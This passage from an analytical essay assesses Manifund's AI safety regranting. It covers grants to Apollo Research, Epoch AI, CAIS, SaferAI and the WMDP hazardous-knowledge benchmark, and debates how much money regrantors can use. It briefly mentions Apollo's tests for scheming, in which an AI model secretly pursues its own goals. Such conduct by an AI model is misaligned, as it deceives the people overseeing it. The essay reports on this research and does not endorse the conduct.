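The $335,000 for Apollo Research was much larger, and its effect is less clear. Tristan Hume, Hubinger and Abramovitch contributed. Hume wrote that two of Apollo's researchers had published work that helped a project at Anthropic, his employer, so he could judge their ability better than most donors. Apollo has since built early tests for scheming, in which an AI model secretly pursues its own goals, and has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. It has grown from eight people to about forty.

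But Apollo already had about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF, including $1,535,480 that Open Philanthropy had recommended for startup costs. The regrants made up about a seventh of Apollo's early money, and they probably paid for more staff and computing at an organization that would have existed anyway. Manifund finds this grant less exciting for that reason, but it still estimates a tenfold return, based on its guess that Apollo's company raised about $20 million in 2026. The objections to the Timaeus figure apply to this estimate too.

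Other funders can also claim Apollo as a success. ARM Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn* lists a $30,103 stipend that Apollo's founder received in July 2022, a year before the regrants, and names Apollo's founding as one of the outcomes. If the earliest donors deserve the most credit, as Manifund argues, this stipend was a better investment than Manifund's regrants. Hobbhahn has since become a Manifund regrantor.

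### A few hits out of 331 grants

Manifund's list has one more entry, a grant for the WMDP benchmark, which tests AI models for hazardous knowledge. The list covers seven of the 201 projects that regrantors had funded by July 2026. Manifund asked Claude Cowork, an AI tool from Anthropic, to rank all the regrants in hindsight, and included its top five and its eighth choice (Bloom and Neuronpedia share an entry). An AI tool working from public information probably ranks projects higher if they later raised money or got attention, and it could easily miss a useful paper or a researcher who quietly took a good job.

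Manifund counts seven of its 201 grants as successes, which makes the program look worse than it should because most of the others are too recent to judge. Six of the seven began in 2023, when Manifund funded 54 projects. Those six make up about one in nine of that year's projects and received roughly a quarter of the money, which is a respectable share if they really are successes.

Manifund responds to the charge of cherry-picking that "giving is hits-based", so "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". This is sound in principle, as long as none of the failures did serious harm. But Manifund would also need to estimate how much good the hits did that wouldn't have happened otherwise. It offers only the 53x figure and the tenfold return on Apollo, both of which measure dollars raised.

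The 53x figure also can't show that regranting works better than other kinds of funding. Manifund's formula gives the same return to everyone who donated to Timaeus in 2023, so SFF's $455,000 would now be worth about $24 million. By this measure, SFF used a slower process and got the same return per dollar on three times as much money. Any funder that made a few hundred AI safety grants before the field's budgets grew could probably produce a list like Manifund's.

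In *Quick thoughts on Manifund's application to Open Philanthropy*, Nuño Sempere proposed a better test in 2023, which was to compare the value of the grants that Manifund, EA Funds, SFF, Open Philanthropy and others made that year and see whether any clear conclusions emerged. He had a $50,000 regranting budget and warned that this might influence his views. Manifund didn't make this comparison in either of its 2026 posts. It suggested that Timaeus might be the best AI safety grant of 2023 by its measure, but gave no figures for other funders' grants.

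Such a comparison would have to divide the credit for projects with several funders, since Timaeus would appear on two lists and Apollo on three. Following up on people who didn't get money would also help. Regrantors passed over most of the proposals in the 2023 open call. Some of those applicants must have come close to getting a regrant, and their later progress would give a rough idea of how Hoogland or Bloom might have done without one.

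## The grants judged a poor fit, and whether later rounds did better

In the 2025 review where he praised the grants to Timaeus and ChinaTalk, Jesse Richardson also named three he thought were a poor fit for regranting: $200,000 to the research group Epoch AI, $250,000 to a project of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), and $100,000 to SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on managing AI risks. He had recently joined Manifund and called the post his "low-confidence, hot takes".

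Austin Chen added that these weren't bad grants and that some recipients deserved much more money. But he wanted regrants to work like early investments in people and projects that others undervalue. These three looked more like top-ups for organizations whose quality other funders could already see, so the money may not have changed much.

The regrantors made all three grants around the start of 2025, shortly before the 2025 round began. Regrants in the 2024 round totaled only about $1.2 million, so these three probably made up close to half of that amount.

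### Epoch AI's confidential benchmark

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had spent his whole 2023 budget on Ethan Perez's projects, made the grant to Epoch, which studies trends in AI progress. Epoch wanted to try out a new benchmark for tracking progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Its Manifund proposal, *For tracking and predicting future AI progress to AGI*, is only a few sentences long. Chen approved the grant because Epoch reasonably feared that competitors would develop the benchmark first, and because he would have been happy to give Epoch unrestricted funding.

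Richardson thought the secrecy removed one of the benefits of regranting, which is that other funders can find a public project and support it. He would also have preferred a smaller grant, or one shared among several regrantors. Epoch already had large funders. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists two other general-support gifts from January 2025, the month of the regrant: $600,000 from Jaan Tallinn and $400,000 from another donor.

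Aschenbrenner had pointed out that Epoch's other funding wasn't for this project. Richardson wondered whether that meant Epoch's leaders and earlier funders thought less of the project. That inference seems a bit unfair to a pilot, but Epoch could presumably have spent some of that $1 million on the benchmark if it was a priority.

Richardson's last objection, that the benchmark could speed up AI development, is more serious because it would apply even if nobody else had been willing to pay. AI companies now train models by rewarding them for correct answers, and a good benchmark can supply the questions and answers. OpenAI had commissioned Epoch's FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had sole access to most of it. Richardson thought speeding up AI makes a catastrophe more likely, though he acknowledged that people disagree about this. Aschenbrenner thought credible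 forecasts of AGI would help policymakers act. Outsiders couldn't weigh these arguments without knowing what the benchmark was. Aschenbrenner expected the full version by about the summer of 2025, but in late 2026 the grant's page still didn't name the benchmark.

### A grant to the regrantor's own organization

Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, gave $250,000 to a CAIS website that publishes articles on AI safety for a wide audience. The site launched in 2025 as AI Frontiers, with Hendrycks as editor-in-chief. Richardson was impressed by the early articles and thought the money was well spent, but he objected that a donor who values Hendrycks's own work can give to CAIS directly. Regranting is useful to a donor who wants Hendrycks to find and judge other people's work, and this grant didn't use that ability.

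Hendrycks disclosed a conflict of interest in his comment on Manifund's *High-quality, timely articles on AI safety*, saying that he would be advising the project. This understates his role, since the proposal lists him first among the team.

Hendrycks disputed the grant's inclusion in the review. He said AI Frontiers had been out for only a couple of weeks, and that his earlier grant for the WMDP benchmark would be a better example because it had similar characteristics and more of a track record. His point about judging a new website is fair, but it doesn't address Richardson's criticism, which wasn't about the website.

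### SaferAI

Richardson worried that SaferAI, which received a grant from Adam Gleave, was growing too fast for its relatively inexperienced leaders. He thought it was short of experience and management capacity as well as money, so money alone might help less than it would elsewhere. He was more comfortable with paying a salary to the executive director, Siméon Campos, who had been living on other grants. SaferAI reported spending the grant on general support and on hiring two machine learning researchers, according to Manifund.

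Richardson got this worry largely from Gleave, who had written about it when he made the grant. Gleave still supported SaferAI. He told Manifund that it was one of very few policy groups in the EU with any traction, and the only one he could think of in France. He also said it couldn't take money from Open Philanthropy, which left it with few other sources of funding.

This is a much better reply than Hendrycks's, because it gives a reason to think the money wouldn't have come from elsewhere. That reason is hard to check, though, because SaferAI had several other funders from the AI safety field and couldn't list them all publicly. Gleave also wrote that he hadn't searched extensively for alternatives and made no claim that this was the best use of the money. He gave SaferAI most of the roughly $125,000 he had left.

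### The warning signs and the advice

Chen saw a pattern in the three grants. Each was for $100,000 or more, went to an established, well-funded organization, and came from a single, extremely busy regrantor.

Chen didn't want to turn these warning signs into rules. Sometimes a regrantor should put everything into one project, and an organization with a good record may use extra money better than a new one. Most regrants have a single backer. Busy people are often busy because they are competent, and he admitted that famous regrantors make it easier for Manifund to raise money.

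Manifund's advice to its 2025 regrantors was that good regrants are often "local, small & fast":

- **Local:** The regrantor finds the project through their own network, before Open Philanthropy or another large funder knows about it. Manifund made an exception for projects that Open Philanthropy knows about but can't fund, for example because of the risk to its reputation.
- **Small:** The recipient has raised less than $1 million, so it probably doesn't have a fundraising team or a long public record.
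- **Fast:** The need is urgent, such as computing, travel or a hire that can't wait. Organizations planning their budget for the year should go to the bigger funders.

SaferAI may qualify for the exception to the first test, which makes it the least convincing of Richardson's three examples.

### Gavin Leech's review

Richardson's contrasting example was a survey of AI safety research. Gavin Leech, a co-founder of the research consultancy Arb, had helped write one in 2023 and wanted to update it for 2024. He posted a public request for $17,600, with a minimum of $8,000 for a basic version. Neel Nanda paid the minimum while Chen was still writing a post to promote the project. A contribution from Ryan Kidd brought the regrants to $9,000.

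Matt Putz, who worked at Open Philanthropy, saw Chen's post, and Open Philanthropy added $5,000. Other donors gave $12,000 through Manifund. On the Manifund page for *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, Leech said that a private donor had offered to cover the remaining gap, and asked people to stop sending him money. Manifund later wrote that Open Philanthropy funded "the rest", which overstates Open Philanthropy's share.

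The low minimum let one regrantor get the work started and other people decide later whether to pay for more. It's less clear that Leech needed a regrantor. Putz pointed out that the project would have been eligible for one of Open Philanthropy's existing programs. Chen replied that this hadn't been obvious to him, and Leech may not have realized it either. In that case, the $9,000 in regrants still had some value because they saved Leech an application and some waiting.

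The new edition came out in December 2024 and got about half as many upvotes as the first on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Leech had also planned a polished report for policymakers, but Open Philanthropy declined to fund it, and the surplus went toward the 2025 edition. Richardson would still have endorsed the grant if he had known all this in advance. Nanda was less sure it was a particularly good grant. Leech is now a regrantor himself and, according to Manifund, is funding a newer edition in full without taking any of the money.

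### The WMDP benchmark

The grant Hendrycks offered as a better example is a good test of Chen's warning signs. In January 2024 he gave $190,000 to a project on removing dangerous knowledge from AI models, and no other regrantor contributed. Manifund's *Removing hazardous knowledge from AIs* lists the project's leaders as Alex Pan, a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, and Nat Li, a third-year undergraduate there. Hendrycks disclosed that he would help advise them. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #32* describes the result as a joint project of CAIS and the data company Scale AI, so his organization had a stake in this grant as well.

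The students used the money to pay consultants and contractors to write test questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) presents 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions test for knowledge that someone would need on the way to building a weapon, so a model that scores well probably knows more than is safe. The project's leaders aimed to leave out any information that was dangerous in itself.

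The benchmark is mainly for research on unlearning, which removes specific knowledge from a trained model while leaving the rest intact. If this works, users can't get that knowledge from the model even if they bypass its safeguards. The team also developed an unlearning method called RMU, which changes how the model represents dangerous topics internally.

Manifund lists the grant among its best and calls WMDP the standard benchmark for hazardous knowledge in unlearning research, but it was describing its own grant in a post asking for donations.

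WMDP therefore has at least three of the four warning signs, and arguably all four if CAIS counts as the established organization. Chen could still be right, because the signs were meant to identify grants that didn't need a regrantor, and a project can succeed without needing one. A donor who trusted Hendrycks could have supported this work through CAIS, as Richardson argued about AI Frontiers. The team had asked for $280,000, but the program had only $190,000 left. The dataset cost more than $200,000 to build, so some money must have come from elsewhere. Manifund's 2026 post doesn't discuss whether the other funders would have paid for the whole project.

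### How the 2025 round compares

Of the 146 grants that Manifund lists for the 2025 round, 82 were for less than $10,000. They included $502 for a researcher to travel from China to a conference and $600 for someone to present a poster in Tokyo. These are the kind of urgent, personal requests that a large funder would struggle to handle. But the 82 grants add up to about $260,000, or an eighth of the round's $2.0 million, while five projects received $865,000.

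| Project | Total from regrantors | Largest contributions | Local, small and fast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | $365,000 from five | Nanda, $200,000 | Mostly not |
| Lyptus Research | $150,000 from one | Joel Becker, $150,000 | Mostly |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $135,000 from four | Alexandra Bates and Lauren Mangla, $50,000 each | Only through the exception |
| Apart Research | $115,000 from four | Richard Ngo, $100,000 | Fast, but not very local |
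| A film about AI | $100,000 from two | Leech, $97,000 | Mostly local and small |

Lyptus fits best, even though its money came from a single regrantor in two large payments. It is an early-stage research group in Sydney, far from most funders, and it needed money to cover a gap, though Becker said his colleagues had heavily influenced his opinion of the group.

The film is a cautionary tale about people gradually losing power to AI systems. Leech vouched for the filmmakers and confirmed that they could work for less than a tenth of the usual cost, which few AI safety funders could have judged.

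Apart Research trains new AI safety researchers, and its funding was about to run out in June 2025. Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong and a conference venue, and is well known in the field. Mangla wrote that it has a harder time than most getting money from the usual funders, and Manifund had allowed an exception for such cases. Marius Hobbhahn gave it $25,000, about half of what he had left, though he admitted it wasn't the kind of work he had planned to fund.

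Forethought fits the advice least, since it was already known and its research had influenced Perez's work. It did have several backers, which Richardson had treated as evidence of quality when he compared Timaeus with Epoch, but that evidence is weaker when regrantors can read one another's reasons before they decide.

The 2025 round was still less concentrated than the 2023 round. Its top three recipients got about a third of the money, down from about 45% in 2023. Only four individual grants reached $100,000.

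Kidd was the most active regrantor, making 38 grants, none above about $20,000, while running MATS. Being busy doesn't seem to limit a regrantor much if their job involves constantly meeting junior researchers. The 2025 round followed Manifund's advice better than the earlier grants did, but most of its projects are too recent to show whether the advice was good.

### How much one regrantor can use

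After his first year, Becker expected each regrantor's returns to fall faster than a central fund's as they gave away more money, because one person hears about only so many projects. The first few grants go to the best of these, which makes the regrantor look unusually good. His $7,200 grant to Robert Long was by far his best, and he had known from the first day that he wanted to make it. He thought his returns dropped sharply after about $10,000, when donors were relying on his taste rather than his private knowledge.

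He also pointed out that more than 30% of Manifund's money had gone to MATS, Apollo Research and the LTFF, none of which seemed to need regranting. The LTFF is itself a grantmaker, so a regrant to it leaves someone else to decide which projects to fund.

Chen replied that most regrantors with $50,000 could use $200,000 to $500,000 a year. Many wrote that they would have given more if they could, and people don't bring ideas for new organizations to a regrantor whose budget can't pay for one. Marcus Abramovitch said he could give away more than $500,000 a year. He thought that with more money, regrantors would fund whole projects instead of having to give a thousand dollars or two in the hope that others would follow.

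Becker partly agreed. He estimated that he could have used more than $400,000 in his first five months, and said he'd be comfortable handling about $1 million part-time. The two sides were mostly answering different questions. A regrantor can probably find $500,000 worth of decent projects, but a donor also needs to know whether a professional fund would have found them too.

Manifund's early forecasts were too optimistic. In 2023, when it had committed $670,000, Manifund guessed it could productively distribute $10 million by the end of the year. By December, several regrantors with large budgets had barely spent them.

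In the 2025 round, Becker gave about $350,000 to six projects, roughly seven times what he gave in 2023. That supports Chen's claim that good regrantors can use bigger budgets. But over 40% of the money went to Lyptus, where Becker relied on his colleagues' judgement as well as his own knowledge. Abramovitch now leads the Falcon Fund, which started in April 2026 and makes grants through Manifund. According to Manifund, the fund had made five grants totaling $140,000 by late September. That is a slower pace than $500,000 a year, though a new fund may need time to get going.

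### The case for a larger round

In its 2026 appeal, Manifund argued that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, and that finding more regrantors is easier than hiring and managing more foundation staff. This argument depends on the same diminishing returns that worried Becker, and it's a good reason to add regrantors.

But Manifund's $5 million plan would do this only in part. Manifund suggested budgets of $200,000 each for 15 proven regrantors ($3 million in total) and $50,000 each for 20 more ($1 million in total). The larger budgets reward people who have already made good grants, which is sensible if Manifund can identify them after two or three years.

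Manifund also now says that even quite busy people can be great regrantors if their jobs bring them good opportunities. The list of people it would like to fund in 2026 includes Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and Gleave, who made the three grants that Richardson criticized. Manifund even mentions AI Frontiers as a point in Hendrycks's favor. Under the smaller $2 million plan, each of them would get $50,000, too little for another grant as large as the ones Richardson criticized. Gleave may not be available, since his Manifund profile says he is no longer active there.

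The other way to grow is for regrantors to supply the money. Manifund hopes to attract employees of AI companies, who know the field well and can now sell some of their shares. It wants them to fund part of their own budgets, and has tried this with a program of very small grants run by Leo Gao. Anyone with at least $50,000 to give can also join as a fully self-funded regrantor.

Many wealthy donors keep their charitable money in donor-advised funds, accounts that usually pay only established charities. Through Manifund, they can also lend money or invest in companies, and any proceeds go back into their Manifund account for later grants. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, has used Manifund to invest $400,000 in the company Equistamp and lend $400,000 to the research lab Ink & Switch. His fund gave $2.77 million through its Manifund account in the first ten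 months of 2026, more than all the regrantors gave in the 2025 round.

Self-funded regranting could grow quickly, but it does not involve a donor choosing someone with better judgement to make the decisions. These regrantors qualify by having money, and their employers may benefit from what they fund, as Anthropic stood to when Tristan Hume supported MATS in 2023.
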